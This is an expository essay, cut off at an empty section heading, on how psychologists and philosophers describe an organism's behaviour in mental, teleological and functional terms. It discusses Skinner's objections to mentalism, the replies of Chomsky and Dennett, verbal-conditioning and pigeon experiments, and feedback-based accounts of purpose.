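# Mental, teleological and functional descriptions of what whole organisms do

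## The question, and the ways of describing what an organism does

Psychologists and philosophers disagree about how to describe and explain what a whole organism does over hours, days or years, such as a person saving for a house or a rat learning a maze. In everyday life people use mental words such as believe, want, imagine and feel. A teleological explanation (from the Greek *telos*, end) explains an act by the end it tends to bring about. A functional description characterises a piece of behaviour by its consequences or its role in a larger system, and leaves out what it is made of. The choice among these became a scientific dispute with behaviourism, the movement that John B. Watson launched in 1913 and B. F. Skinner reworked from the 1930s onwards.

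Suppose a dog goes to the front door at six each evening and stays there until its owner comes home. A mental description is that the dog expects her. A teleological description is that it waits in order to meet her. A third account is that, on most past evenings, a greeting and a bowl of food have followed the waiting. A fourth is that some clock-like process in the dog's brain reaches a certain stage and triggers the walk to the door. All four could be true at once.

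Now suppose the owner changes jobs and comes home at seven. Every account predicts that the dog will be at the door at six on the first evening, since it has met nothing new. After that their predictions differ. If the dog expects her at six, her later arrival should change that expectation, but the word "expects" doesn't imply how quickly, so the change might take one evening or ten. The word does imply some sensitivity to evidence, so the sound of her car at four should bring the dog to the door then, even if waiting at four has never led to anything. (A behaviourist would reply that the dog's past experience with the sound explains this.) On the account by purpose, the dog should end up waiting when and where waiting leads to a meeting, which means at seven, or at the back door if she starts to use that, but the account doesn't predict how the dog's behaviour will change along the way.

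We can predict more of how the dog's behaviour will change from the history of consequences. Waiting at six no longer leads to a greeting, so it should dwindle, which behaviourists call extinction, while waiting nearer seven should increase. The decline should be slower if the owner had always been unpunctual, so that waiting was rewarded only now and then. The prediction from the mechanism depends on what sets the dog's internal clock. If only daylight sets it, the dog would keep going to the door at the old hour, but if meals set it, the time of waiting would shift with the meals.

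Something close to this experiment happens every autumn when the clocks go back. For *The impact of Daylight Saving Time on dog activity*, Nagendran, Li and colleagues (2025) put activity sensors on 25 sled dogs in an Ontario kennel whose handlers always arrive at 7:30 by the clock, which was an hour later by the sun after the change. In the hour before the handlers arrived, the dogs' average activity count tripled, from 3,659 in the week before to 10,983 on the first morning. On the second morning it was 4,124, not statistically different from the week before. Daylight alone cannot have triggered the activity, because the sun now rose well before the handlers came, yet by the second morning the dogs were mostly still at that time. The result does not show whether the dogs expected the handlers, were acting from a history of consequences, or were following an internal clock set by the handlers'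 visits. The dogs adjusted after one morning, which fits an expectation that has just proved false, but adjusting over a week would have fitted one too. The researchers also suspect that dogs housed together set one another off, in which case these were not 25 independent tests. The study's 29 pet dogs showed no disturbance, but that test was weaker because it counted activity only within half an hour of the owner's getting up, and so would miss a dog that was on its feet an hour too early.

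### Operants, reinforcement and private events

The account by past consequences has a technical vocabulary, mostly Skinner's. The philosopher Filipe Lazzeri (2017) lays out the assumptions behind it in *The Place of Ordinary Psychological Categories in Behavior Analysis*. A reflex, or respondent, depends on what happens just before it, as a flinch depends on a bang. An operant is a class of actions that share an effect and depend on what has followed such actions in the past. Walking, trotting and limping to the door all belong to one operant because each puts the dog where its owner will come in. Reinforcement is the process by which a consequence makes such a class more frequent. The contingency of reinforcement is the relation between a situation (the hall, around six), an action (waiting) and a consequence (greeting and food) that changes how often the action occurs. The dog sleeps at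 noon, when waiting in the hall brings no greeting or food.

A contingency can sustain actions that it never rewards. The behaviour analyst Philip Hineline (2013), in *The Evolving Behaviorist/Mentalist Disagreements*, describes a lever that delivers a reward only if at least 20 seconds have passed since the last press. Many presses come after 16 to 19 seconds, and they persist even though they are never rewarded. If the experimenter shortens the interval to 10 seconds, these early presses shift to 8 or 9 seconds. A dog that turns up at ten to six may be doing much the same thing, in which case its earliness needs no separate explanation.

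Overt behaviour is whatever an organism does that others could observe. A private event, such as silent speech or a toothache, can be observed only by the person in whom it occurs. Skinner included private events in his science. According to Lazzeri, he treated working out the cost of a trip "in the head" as behaviour and a dry throat as a stimulus inside the body, and he denied that what we feel causes what we do. The distinction between overt and private depends on who can observe the event, and instruments can change that. Hineline describes a 1959 experiment in which Hefferline, Keenan and Harford used electrodes to record thumb twitches too slight to produce any visible movement, which even the participants could not have observed unaided. Each twitch stopped or postponed a noise that was spoiling recorded music. The twitches were operant behaviour, since they varied with these consequences,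 although the participants could not say what they were doing to bring the consequences about.

### Causes, and what counts as explaining

Aristotle treated the search for causes as a search for answers to the question "why?", and he distinguished four kinds of cause (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Aristotle on Causality*). In *The Four Causes of Behavior*, Killeen (2001) translates them for psychologists as triggers (efficient causes), underlying mechanisms (material causes), models (formal causes) and functions (final causes). Arguments about mental terms usually need only a coarser division, between efficient and final causes. An efficient cause is a prior event or mechanism that brings something about, and it answers "how?". A final cause is the end or larger pattern that an act serves, and it answers "what for?".

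The psychologist Howard Rachlin used this division to sort schools of psychology, arguing that physiological psychology, cognitive psychology and Skinner's behaviourism all look for efficient causes, whereas his own teleological behaviourism looks for final ones. Skinner's own division, in Lazzeri's account, was between the nervous system, which explains how behaviour happens, and evolution, learning and culture, which explain why. Years of greetings at six therefore count as part of the "why" for Skinner but as an efficient cause for Rachlin. Biologists divide the question further. *On aims and methods of psychiatry* cites the ethologist Nicolaas Tinbergen, who in 1963 wanted any full account of behaviour to cover its mechanism, its development in the individual, its survival value and its evolutionary history. Two people who give different answers to "why does the dog wait?" may therefore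 be answering different questions and not disagree.

They may also differ over whether they are explaining anything. "The dog is at the door by six on most weekdays" is a description. An explanation adds something the waiting depends on, so that one can say how the waiting would differ if that thing were different. "The dog expects her" can be a description or an explanation. It may sum up what the dog does around six, when it pricks up its ears at each car and lies down again if the car is a neighbour's, or it may name a state inside the dog that sends it to the door. Radical behaviourists call the second use, or one version of it, mentalism. *Mentalism as a Radical Behaviorist Views It* (Moore, 2013) defines mentalism as attributing the cause of behaviour to phenomena in some dimension outside behaviour, whether that dimension is called mental, cognitive or spiritual. By this definition,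 someone who uses mental vocabulary only to sum up behaviour is not a mentalist.

Skinner and cognitive psychologists disagree even about what would count as a successful explanation. Hineline quotes the psychologist Wessells, who says that for Skinner no theory of inner events could explain behaviour, however well made, whereas cognitive psychologists think that orderly relations between environment and behaviour explain nothing until someone has found the inner process that connects them.

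### Three meanings of "functional"

When behaviour analysts speak of a functional relation, they mean that behaviour varies with some condition in the environment, much as one variable in mathematics is a function of another. They establish such a relation by changing the condition and recording what happens to the behaviour. For example, if a pet's owner starts coming home at seven, the time at which the pet waits shifts too. According to Schlinger (2013), in *A Functional Analysis of Psychological Terms Redux*, Skinner proposed in 1945 that psychologists treat psychological terms in the same way, by finding out which circumstances lead people to utter them instead of debating what they mean.

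In biology and in ordinary speech, the function of a thing is its purpose. *Efficient, Formal, Material, and Final Causes in Biology and Technology* uses the word this way when it equates final causation with the question of function or purpose in living beings. In this sense, the function of the dog's waiting is to meet its owner, as the function of a heart is to pump blood.

Philosophers of mind use "function" in another sense, to mean a state's causal role in a system. Jerry Fodor, whom Hineline quotes, held that a mental state can be defined by its causal relations to other mental states. On this view, the dog's expectation is any state, regardless of what it is made of, that arises from past arrivals and the time of day and, together with a wish to see her, sends the dog to the door.

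It is easy to slip from one use to another, but a small change to the example shows how they differ. Suppose the owner moves out for good and the dog goes on waiting for a month. Greetings no longer follow the waiting, so an explanation that relies on this relation between behaviour and environment can appeal only to its history. The waiting may still be for meeting her, even though it will not lead to a meeting. The dog may also still be in a state that has the causal role of an expectation.

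### Four answers about mental words

| What to do with mental terms | Who holds this | What "the dog expects its owner" comes to |
|---|---|---|
| Replace them in science | Skinner | A loose phrase, to give up in favour of the history of greetings and food at six |
| Identify them with patterns of behaviour | Rachlin | A name for what the dog does over weeks, tonight's waiting included |
| Keep them as useful descriptions | Daniel Dennett, Gordon Foxall | A way of predicting or interpreting the dog that need not pick out a separate item in its head |
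| Take them as names of inner causes | Most cognitive psychologists | A state in the dog that helps to produce the walk to the door |

These rows simplify the views of the people in them. Behaviourists, for example, disagree too much among themselves to fit in one row. Zilio and Carrara (2021), in *Contemporary Behaviorisms in Debate*, collect seven current varieties, including Rachlin's and Foxall's. Skinner wavered over what mental words mean. Lazzeri finds passages in which Skinner analyses fear or sadness as real interactions with the environment, and others in which he dismisses most such terms as explanatory fictions. Skinner was firmer about their place in a science, and would admit only a few, carefully redefined.

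Dennett, a philosopher, keeps the concepts of belief and desire because they let us predict what a system will do if we treat it as rational. Foxall, who studies consumer choice, starts from a behavioural account and uses mental terms for what that account cannot explain. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice*, a paper in his research programme, identifies this as certain continuities and breaks in behaviour, and the person's own experience. Those who take mental terms to name inner causes usually rely on a rule set out in *The practical other*, that an agent who wants something and believes an action will bring it about will perform that action. The rule predicts what the dog will do only once someone has specified what it wants and believes.

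Of mental, teleological and functional descriptions, Rachlin treats the first two as the same. In a 2012 interview, summarised in Behaviorist Book Club's *Practitioner Development*, he explains an activity by its purpose within some larger activity and holds that mental terms are identical with extended patterns of overt behaviour. On this view, whether we say that the dog expects its owner or that it waits in order to meet her, we are placing tonight's waiting in the same long pattern.

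One need not accept Rachlin's view to see that mental and teleological descriptions overlap. *The Five Marks of the Mental* observes that everyday mental explanation is already teleological: a man takes an umbrella because he believes it will rain later and wants to stay dry. According to *On Having a Goal*, many behaviour analysts avoid the word "goal" because they suspect that it brings in a hypothetical mental cause, though they write freely about the goals of their own research. Lacey (1995), in *Teleological Behaviorism And The Intentional Scheme*, credits Rachlin with seeing, as Skinner did not, that an adequate account of human behaviour needs mental terms, but argues that his theory fails because it gives the agent's own point of view no essential part in explanation.

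### One cause, one effect

Hineline traces much of the disagreement to grammar. He argues that explanatory prose works in pairs, such as agent and action or cause and effect, while the facts have three parts: the organism and the processes within it, its behaviour, and its present and past environment. Because the behaviour is what needs explaining, a writer has one place left in the sentence and gives it to either the organism or the environment. For example, "The dog waits because it expects her" leaves out the past evenings that made it expect her, while "The dog waits because food has followed waiting" leaves out what the dog itself contributes. Most people favour the organism, a bias that social psychologists call the fundamental attribution error. Hineline reports that these psychologists often show the same bias when theorising about it.

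Whether an account uses mental words does not determine whether it explains behaviour by events inside the organism or by external objects and goals. The neobehaviourists of the mid-twentieth century dropped mental terms but still explained behaviour by internal events, which they gave physical-sounding names. Rachlin keeps the mental terms and explains behaviour by external objects and goals.

Grammar probably explains less than Hineline hopes. A longer sentence can hold all three parts, but it would not settle the dispute Wessells describes over whether an explanation requires an inner process. Hineline's point holds up better as advice about evidence. Nagendran and colleagues found that older sled dogs were less active than younger ones in the hour before the handlers came. All the dogs lived by the same timetable, so the handlers' hours cannot account for that difference, but nobody could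 have known from age alone what time of the morning to look for it.

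## Why radical behaviourists reject mental terms as explanations

Radical behaviourists object to mentalism as a form of explanation, but they do not deny that people have toothaches, hopes and thoughts. In *About Behaviorism*, Skinner (1974) listed common criticisms of behaviourism that he thought wrong, and the first was that it ignores consciousness, feelings and states of mind. Mentalism by definition posits a separate inner dimension, and Moore lists three further assumptions behind it. The first is that this dimension contains unobservable states and processes that actively transform what reaches the organism from the world. The second is that a proper explanation must cite these states as causes. The third is that psychologists should therefore study the states themselves and use behaviour mainly as evidence about them.

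A materialist can still be a mentalist under this definition. Moore includes psychologists who treat the mind as software running on the brain, and behaviourists who, like Edward Tolman in the 1930s, put an "intervening variable" between stimulus and response. "Expectation", "a stored representation of six o'clock" and "variable E" would all be mentalistic if someone offered them, instead of the dog's history, as the cause of its waiting. The objection is practical. Moore argues that such an explanation does not identify what a scientist could do to produce or change the behaviour.

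### Causes inferred from their effects

Skinner gave a full version of the argument in *Science and Human Behavior* (1953), which the B. F. Skinner Foundation (2014) later put online. Some of the explanations he attacks there only repeat the facts. "He smokes a great deal" and "He has the smoking habit" report the same thing, so neither can explain the other. But the second sounds like a discovery, so people stop looking for a cause. In other cases people make up a cause to fit the behaviour. They say that a professor goes to the wrong classroom because his mind is absent, and forgets to set the reading because it has slipped his mind, giving his mind whatever property each mistake requires. Skinner was equally critical of unsupported claims about the brain. In the First World War, he notes, people attributed "shell shock" to damage that explosions had done to the nervous system, although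 nobody had direct evidence of the damage.

Grammar makes it easy to treat mental terms as explanations. We describe someone as acting intelligently, then as showing intelligence, and finally as acting that way because of their intelligence. Moore quotes Skinner's comparison with viscosity. There is no harm in measuring a fluid's viscosity, but saying "it flows slowly because it is viscous" does not explain the slow flow, as an account of the fluid's molecules would.

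The charge of circularity is fair when a single piece of behaviour is the only evidence for the state that is supposed to explain it. It is much weaker when the evidence comes from elsewhere. If the dog pricks up its ears at every car around six, we might infer that it expects its owner, and predict that it will ignore the front door on an evening when it has already seen her come in at the back. The inference and the prediction concern different acts, and the prediction could fail. Engineers similarly measure viscosity with an instrument and use it to predict the flow through a pipe. Skinner accepted early physiologists' inferences about neural processes as legitimate theories, and objected only when they used them to explain the behaviour they had started from. He therefore needed other arguments against people who use mental terms without this circularity.

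### The middle link

In *Science and Human Behavior* Skinner describes a causal chain with three links: something done to the organism from outside, such as withholding water; an inner condition, thirst; and a kind of behaviour, drinking. If we infer the thirst from the drinking, explaining the drinking by thirst is empty. If we infer it from the hours without water, we still need to know about those hours. If each link determines the next, then thirst (*s*) is a function of deprivation (*e*), and drinking (*b*) is a function of thirst, so that *s* = f(*e*) and *b* = g(*s*). Then *b* = g(f(*e*)), and an experimenter can study how drinking depends on deprivation without mentioning *s*. Skinner concluded that inner states may well exist but "are not relevant in a functional analysis".

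The algebra is sound, but it deals with only one operation and one behaviour. Suppose an experimenter can withhold water, feed the animal salt or make it sweat, and can measure how much it drinks, how hard it works for water and how bitter a drink it will accept. Linking each operation directly to each behaviour takes nine relations. Putting a single state of thirst between them takes six, three leading into it and three leading out. Assuming a single state also yields a prediction that the nine relations do not. If two operations make the animal drink equally, they should also make it work equally hard, and if they don't, thirst is more than one state. The psychologist Neal Miller argued along these lines in 1959. A radical behaviourist can answer that thirst is then merely a compact way of writing the nine relations, which may be so, but thirst is no longer irrelevant to the analysis.

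Ten years later, in "Behaviorism at Fifty" (reprinted in Skinner, 1969, *Contingencies of Reinforcement*), Skinner called such states "mental way stations" and complained that explanations tend to stop at them. A therapist attributes a patient's troubles to anxiety but never accounts for the anxiety, or a teacher says that a pupil has understood a passage but never specifies what the pupil can now do. He thought psychoanalysts had described thousands of memories as repressed because they were painful but had hardly ever suggested why they were painful, though he gave no count. A writer can meet this complaint by continuing the explanation past the mental state. Skinner allowed that a complete causal sequence might include way stations.

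The essay also describes a classroom demonstration in which Skinner's students watched a hungry pigeon learn to turn clockwise by receiving food for closer and closer approximations to a full turn. When asked to write down what they had seen, the students reported that the bird expected reinforcement, hoped that the food would come back, or felt that its action would bring food. Skinner restated each report more plainly. For example, the bird that "expected reinforcement for the right kind of behaviour" had received food when it behaved in a given way. The observable change was that it turned more often and more skilfully. He argued that the students were describing what they would have felt in the pigeon's place, and that they had learned to apply those words to themselves from people who could see no more of them than they could see of the pigeon.

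### What an experimenter can change

Skinner also preferred environmental explanations because he wanted a science that could change behaviour as well as predict it. An experimenter makes an animal thirsty by withholding water or adding salt to its food. We change how a man votes by changing what he reads and hears, even if we describe this as changing his opinions. In 1953 Skinner wrote that nobody could alter neural processes directly at the right moment, or alter a mental state at all. He added that even if somebody found a way, people would still control most behaviour through the environment, and this control would still need analysing.

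The claim about neural processes was too strong even then. Walter Hess, who shared the 1949 Nobel Prize in medicine, had already produced behaviour in cats by stimulating their brains electrically. Experimenters can now induce thirst. In *Thirst Driving and Suppressing Signals Encoded by Distinct Neural Populations in the Brain*, Oka, Ye and Zuker (2015) used light to activate a particular group of neurons in mice that had already drunk their fill, and the mice started drinking. The factual premise is therefore false, at least for some states in some animals, but this doesn't refute Skinner's "even if" argument.

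Toothache raises a similar difficulty. According to Moore, an infected tooth causes both the pain and the taking of a painkiller, so the pain is not what makes the patient take the pill. But when a dentist's injection ends the pain, the patient stops taking painkillers even though the infection is still there, so the behaviour tracks the pain rather than the infection. A behaviourist can treat the injection as another environmental variable and still predict the behaviour correctly. But it is hard to say why the account should group injections, aspirin and a cured infection together, except that each of them ends the pain.

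### The little man and the inner picture

Skinner's best-known objection is that mental explanations put a second person inside the first. This inner man wants things and steers the body to get them, as a driver steers a car. We then have to explain what the inner man does. In "Behaviorism at Fifty" Skinner imagines coating the back of the brain with photographic emulsion and developing it to find a fair picture of whatever the person was looking at. He thought this result, which many people would call a triumph, would be a disaster, because we would still have to ask how the organism sees the picture, and would have less of the brain left in which to look for an answer. He preferred to treat seeing as something the organism does, which it can do even when the thing seen is absent.

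In "Why I Am Not a Cognitive Psychologist" (1977; also in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Reflections on Behaviorism and Society*, Chapter 8), Skinner argued that cognitive psychologists take relations between an organism and its environment and invent "internal surrogates" for them. Pavlov's dog hears a bell, gets food, and after enough repetitions salivates at the bell. The usual explanation is that the dog associates the bell with food. Skinner replied, "But it was Pavlov who associated them!" Something in the dog must also have changed, or the bell would have no effect the next day. Skinner expected physiologists to find out what it was, and thought that cognitive constructs gave them "a misleading account" of what to look for. The dispute is therefore about whether psychologists' guesses about that change, made before anyone can observe it, help or hinder the search for it.

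In *Brainstorms* (1978), Dennett replied to the threat of a regress. He argued that a little man inside the head fails as an explanation only if he has all the abilities he was brought in to explain. A theorist can instead divide the work among several agents, each stupider than the whole person, and keep dividing it among stupider ones until the remaining jobs are simple enough for a machine. Chess programs already worked this way. The reply defends theories that spell out this division of labour, but not explanations that just attribute a decision to a "decision-maker" in the brain, and Skinner criticised many of that sort.

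### How people learn the word "toothache"

Skinner denied that mental words name causes, but he still studied how people use them. *The operational analysis of psychological terms* (1945) proposes looking for the circumstances in which people utter them, which means giving up the idea that a word must stand for an object. Moore compares uttering a word to pressing the accelerator at a green light. The light is the occasion for pressing, but pressing does not refer to the light. On this account, a belief is a tendency to act, which can be stronger or weaker. Our belief that there is cheese in the fridge is our tendency to go there when we want cheese, and we soon lose it if the fridge is empty.

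Toothache is a harder case. A parent teaching a child the word "red" can see the same ball as the child, approve when the child is right and correct it when it is wrong. Nobody but the child has access to the ache. How then, B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record. Chapter 28*, a reprint of the 1945 paper, asks, can people with no contact with the tooth reinforce the word at the right moments? Skinner's answer was that they rely on things they can observe, in four ways:

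- They go by something public that accompanies the pain. A dentist may find the cavity, and a parent may have seen the swing hit the child in the mouth.
- They go by what else the child does. Skinner thought that "toothache" is generally taught like this, from a hand held to the jaw, a grimace or a groan, although the inference sometimes goes wrong.
- They teach the child to describe its own visible behaviour. A child learns to say "I'm grinding my teeth" when others can hear it, and can later say so when only the feeling in the jaw is left.
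- They leave the child to extend a word from one case to a similar one. Having learned to call the prick of a pin sharp, it calls a pain in the tooth sharp too.

In each case, something public controls the word at first, and the private sensation then takes over some of that control. Skinner admitted that we can never be certain how much. Intense pain probably dominates when we describe a toothache, but the private sensation may matter far less when we describe our own behaviour.

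Self-knowledge therefore depends on other people and is often poor. A community cannot teach a child to tell diffidence from embarrassment as reliably as it teaches them to tell red from orange, because it cannot check which feeling the child has. This reverses the traditional view that we know our own minds better than anything else. Unlike behaviourists who excluded whatever only one person could observe, Skinner insisted that his toothache was "just as physical as my typewriter", though private, and that a science could study how people come to talk about it.

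This account of learning is plausible, and it explains why people agree more about the words for pains than about the words for moods. But it assumes that there is a private stimulus for the word to attach to. Skinner saw that this was awkward, because a scientist predicting what someone will say should know the stimulus independently, but here we infer it from what they say. Later behaviourists disagree about whether he should have included private events in his theory at all.

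### Shaping conversation

If talk is operant behaviour, its consequences should change it. Joel Greenspoon (1955), in *The Reinforcing Effect of Two Spoken Sounds on the Frequency of Two Responses*, asked students to say whatever single words came to mind for 50 minutes. During the first half, he murmured "mmm-hmm" to some of them after every plural noun. They produced more plurals than students who heard nothing, while a disapproving "huh-uh" had the opposite effect. He excluded from the analysis the ten of his 75 students who could say what the sound depended on. Richard Centers (1963) tested the idea in a waiting room, where participants thought they were just chatting with another volunteer. The other person was working for Centers and encouraged certain kinds of remark, such as opinions, for part of the conversation. Centers reported that talk could be conditioned there too.

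Critics suspected that Greenspoon's participants had worked out what the experimenter liked. Don Dulany (1961), in *Hypotheses and Habits in Verbal "Operant Conditioning"*, repeated Greenspoon's procedure and questioned people more closely. Many thought the experimenter's "mmm-hmm" meant they should stay on the same subject. Someone who hears it after saying "diamonds" and goes on to "rubies" and "pearls" will keep producing plurals without thinking about plurals. By Greenspoon's standard, this person is unaware of the rule, yet they are acting on a hypothesis that happens to work. Dulany found that plurals increased only among people who held this hypothesis.

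That result seriously weakens the claim that approval strengthens speech automatically. It doesn't quite overturn it, because people questioned after the session may form the hypothesis while answering, and a behaviourist will ask what history produced the hypothesis. The thumb twitches that Hefferline, Keenan and Harford recorded in 1959 are better evidence of learning without awareness, since the participants could not observe them, but twitching is very different from conversation. In the studies of speech, people's beliefs about what was going on predicted their behaviour better than the contingency alone did.

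### Pigeons that seem to talk and think

Skinner and his colleagues also tried to show that the right history of reinforcement could produce behaviour that people usually attribute to a mind. In *Symbolic Communication Between Two Pigeons*, Epstein, Lanza and Skinner (1980) housed two birds, Jack and Jill, on either side of a clear partition. Jack pecked a key labelled "What color?". Jill looked behind a curtain at a red, green or yellow light that Jack could not see, and pecked the letter for that colour. Jack then pecked a key labelled "Thank you", which gave Jill food, and pecked the matching colour to get his own. Two years earlier, researchers had described a comparable exchange between chimpanzees as symbolic communication. The experimenters had trained each step separately with food, and did not need to suppose that either pigeon wanted to inform the other.

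In the 1910s Wolfgang Köhler watched chimpanzees push a box under a hanging banana and climb on it, and credited them with insight. In *"Insight" in the Pigeon*, Epstein, Kirshnit and colleagues (1984) taught pigeons to push a small box towards a spot on the floor and, in separate sessions, to climb on a fixed box and peck a toy banana. The birds also learned that jumping and flying at the banana did not work. They were then tested with the banana out of reach and a box some distance away. Birds with the full training looked back and forth between the two, began to push the box towards the banana, stopped beneath it, climbed up and pecked, although nobody had trained them to do this. Birds that had never learned to push failed. Birds that had learned to push, but not towards a target, pushed the box about aimlessly.

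We can predict which birds would succeed from their training histories, but not from the statement that the successful ones "saw the solution". This is the best laboratory support for Skinner's claim that a mental description can hide the variables that matter. It does not show that no further process is at work. The experimenters knew the solution and chose the training to fit it, whereas a chimpanzee or a person usually arrives with a long and unrecorded history. We also still need to explain how the birds combined two separately learned skills in the right order the first time.

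### Stretching the technical terms

The linguist Noam Chomsky attacked the whole programme in *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior* (1959). He accepted that "stimulus", "response" and "reinforcement" have clear meanings in an experiment with a rat and a lever, but argued that they lost those meanings and only sounded scientific when Skinner applied them to ordinary speech. If someone looks at a painting and says "Dutch", Skinner attributes the remark to subtle properties of the picture. But the person could instead have said that it was hanging too low, that it clashed with the wallpaper, or that it recalled last summer's camping trip. We can find a property to serve as the stimulus for each remark, but only after hearing the remark. Skinner also held that people may talk to themselves, or write for readers not yet born, because of the reinforcement it brings. Chomsky concluded that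 "Y reinforces X" had become another way of saying that X likes or wants Y. If Chomsky was right, Skinner was still using mental terms, but under technical names that made them vaguer.

Kenneth MacCorquodale (1970), in *On Chomsky's Review of Skinner's Verbal Behavior*, answered that Skinner had offered a hypothesis that the laws found in the laboratory also cover speech, and that the lack of confirmation so far was no objection to it. A remark depends on several variables at once, including the listener, the speaker's past and whatever has just happened, so the same painting can lead to many different remarks. An experimenter could find out what controls the remark "Dutch" by changing the painting and seeing when the speaker stops saying it.

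Skinner defended applying laboratory terms where he could not experiment by comparing this to geophysics, in which scientists interpret the earth's interior by laws established under pressure in the laboratory, though nobody can visit the core. He conceded that nobody can specify exactly the contingencies that maintain everyday speech. The comparison seems to me to fail there, since geophysicists can estimate conditions in the core from earthquake waves before they apply their laws, whereas an interpreter of the remark about the camping trip has only the remark. MacCorquodale shows that the terms could have content outside the laboratory, but Chomsky is right that they have none where nobody has tried to identify the stimulus independently.

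### The robbery

Dennett made a related point in "Skinner Skinned", a chapter of *Brainstorms*. A man who has never been robbed hands his wallet to a gunman who demands it. No one has ever reinforced him for doing this, so Skinner must say that the act belongs to some wider class for which the man does have a history of reinforcement. It is hard to say which class that is. The man has had no practice in giving his belongings to armed strangers, and if he has been threatened before, what worked then may have been an apology, which does not occur to him now. Dennett's explanation is that the man believes he may be shot, wants to live, and sees that giving up the wallet is his best chance. This explanation also lets us predict what he would do if the gunman demanded his watch, or if the gun were plainly a toy.

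A behaviourist has more to say than Dennett allows. In his foreword to a later edition of *Contingencies of Reinforcement*, David Palmer points out that much human behaviour appears complete the first time it occurs. People who need to get to Boston, for example, follow directions rather than wander about until they find it. Skinner called this rule-governed behaviour, and traced it to a long history in which following instructions has paid off. The man with the wallet has obeyed thousands of instructions and heard many stories about robberies. But he has also ignored thousands of instructions, and the behaviourist still has no way to say beforehand which part of that history will govern what he does. In practice we pick out the relevant part by asking what he believes the gunman is threatening to do.

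Dennett also thought Skinner distrusted mental explanations because they assume that the agent is rational, and rationality is among the things psychology has to explain. Dennett accepted this point but thought Skinner was wrong to suppose that a mechanical explanation of an act shows the agent had no reasons for it. Sometimes it does, as when an animal's apparently clever routine turns out to run the same way even after it has become pointless. But a chess program's moves can still be good when a full account of its circuits explains how it came to make them.

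### Whether ordinary words name inner causes at all

Chomsky and Dennett defend mental explanation against Skinner, whereas Lazzeri accepts most of Skinner's science but objects to how he interprets mental terms. Lazzeri finds four arguments in Skinner for keeping everyday mental terms out of a science of behaviour: they embody a false idea of what causes behaviour, hinder its prediction and control, lead to wasteful research built on hypotheses, and are too many and too vague. The first two arguments assume that words like "intend" and "fear" refer to inner events that explain what we do. Lazzeri, following the philosophers Gilbert Ryle and Ludwig Wittgenstein, rejects this assumption.

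His evidence is how people use mental terms. We say that a dog is hungry, and it would be odd to say that its brain is. Nobody asks where in the body a desire is located. We judge whether an owl is angry by whether it shrieks and attacks when someone comes near its nest. A woman can intend to become a philosopher while she is swimming, because "intend" sums up what she does and would do on suitable occasions, not an event inside her. On this view, Skinner accepted cognitive psychologists' account of what the words meant, and so rejected the words along with the theory.

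These observations don't establish quite as much as Lazzeri wants. We say that a patient has malaria, not that her blood has it, and doctors suspected malaria from bouts of shivering and fever long before anyone knew of the parasite, yet malaria is an inner cause of the shivering. How we apply a word, and the signs we go by, leave open whether it refers to a pattern in what someone does or to something inside that produces the pattern. Even so, this damages Skinner's case, which depends on the everyday words referring to inner causes. It doesn't answer the complaint that the words are vague and overlap, but Lazzeri replies that behaviour analysts could define the ones they need, as they do with their other terms. They could then say that the dog expects its owner and go on to ask on which evenings it learned to, and Skinner's complaint about unfinished explanations would no longer apply.

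## What it means to explain behaviour by its purpose

Someone who distrusts the word "expects" may prefer to say that the dog waits at the door in order to meet its owner. But this seems to explain the waiting by a later event, which cannot have caused it and which never happens if the owner misses her train. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology*, the biologist Ernst Mayr gave this apparent causation from the future as one of four reasons why talk of purposes remains controversial in biology.

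An account of purpose has to show how an end can explain an act that comes before it and may never achieve it. It also has to identify correctly which behaviour has a purpose. For example, it should attribute a purpose to a cat that crouches at a mousehole, waiting for a mouse, even if the hole has been empty for a week. It should not attribute one to a river, which reaches the sea far more reliably than cats catch mice but does not flow in order to get there.

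### Steering by error

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) argued in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* that purpose had fallen into disrepute chiefly because people had defined it as a cause that comes later than its effect. They wanted a definition that would fit both animals and machines. They counted any change in a thing that an outsider can detect as behaviour, and called the behaviour active if the thing itself supplies the energy. Active behaviour is purposeful if we can interpret it as directed to a final condition, in which the thing stands in a definite relation to some other object or event. A clock's movement is orderly but not purposeful, because its hands move towards no final position.

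They admitted that "can interpret" is vague, and added the stricter idea of negative feedback, in which the gap between a thing's present state and its goal controls what it does next. A homing torpedo that has veered to the left of a ship turns right, and turns less as the gap closes. They reserved "teleological" for behaviour of this sort. A cat chasing a mouse qualifies, and it also predicts, because it runs towards where the mouse is about to be. A snake's strike at a frog is purposeful but not teleological, because it is over too quickly for the snake to correct it.

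The gap between the current state and the goal exists now, so nothing has to act from the future. Rosenblueth and colleagues also used this idea to propose that the main function of the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. A machine whose feedback overcorrects swings from side to side in larger and larger movements and misses its target. People with disease of the cerebellum do something similar when they lift a glass of water. The hand swings more widely as the glass nears the mouth, and the water spills.

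Their scheme excludes the river because gravity moves the water, which makes the river's behaviour passive. The exclusion is right, but passivity is a poor reason for it. They also class a bird's soaring as passive, so a vulture gliding down to a carcass would have no purpose either. The absence of feedback is a better reason, because nothing in a river's flow depends on how far it still has to go to the sea. The Jordan flows just as readily down to the Dead Sea, more than 400 metres below sea level, and ends there.

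The cat is a harder case because there is no mouse to send the "signals from the goal" that Rosenblueth and colleagues required. The philosopher Israel Scheffler pressed this problem of the missing goal in 1959. One can answer that the goal is a setting inside the cat, like the temperature set on a thermostat, which keeps calling for heat even when the boiler has broken down. The answer works, but it makes the goal something in the animal that stands for an absent state of affairs. Castelfranchi (2022), in *Purposiveness of Human Behavior*, classes goals in this control-theory sense as mental representations, so a behaviourist who adopted feedback to avoid such representations would still be relying on them.

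### What the goal requires

Charles Taylor, a philosopher who attacked the stimulus-response psychology of his day, offered another solution in *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964). On his analysis, an explanation is teleological if the act occurs because the goal requires it in that situation. This requirement is a fact about the present situation, and it holds whether or not the agent ever attains the goal.

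Suppose a fence stands between a cat and a bird. The cat goes around the fence, although its first steps take it further from the bird. If the fence had a gap, the cat would go through it instead. The cat's movements change with what its goal requires. A river does not adjust its course in this way to reach the sea. Where the ground rises by a metre along the way, the water collects behind the rise until it overflows or evaporates.

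The cat waiting at an empty mousehole is a problem for Taylor's account too, because catching a mouse does not require waiting there. Taylor could reply that the cat waits because its goal requires waiting, given the situation as the cat sees it. But then the cat has to see the situation in some way, which is at least close to having a belief. "Requires" is also too strong, because a commuter who could get to work by train or bicycle can still take the bus in order to get there.

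### Wright's two clauses

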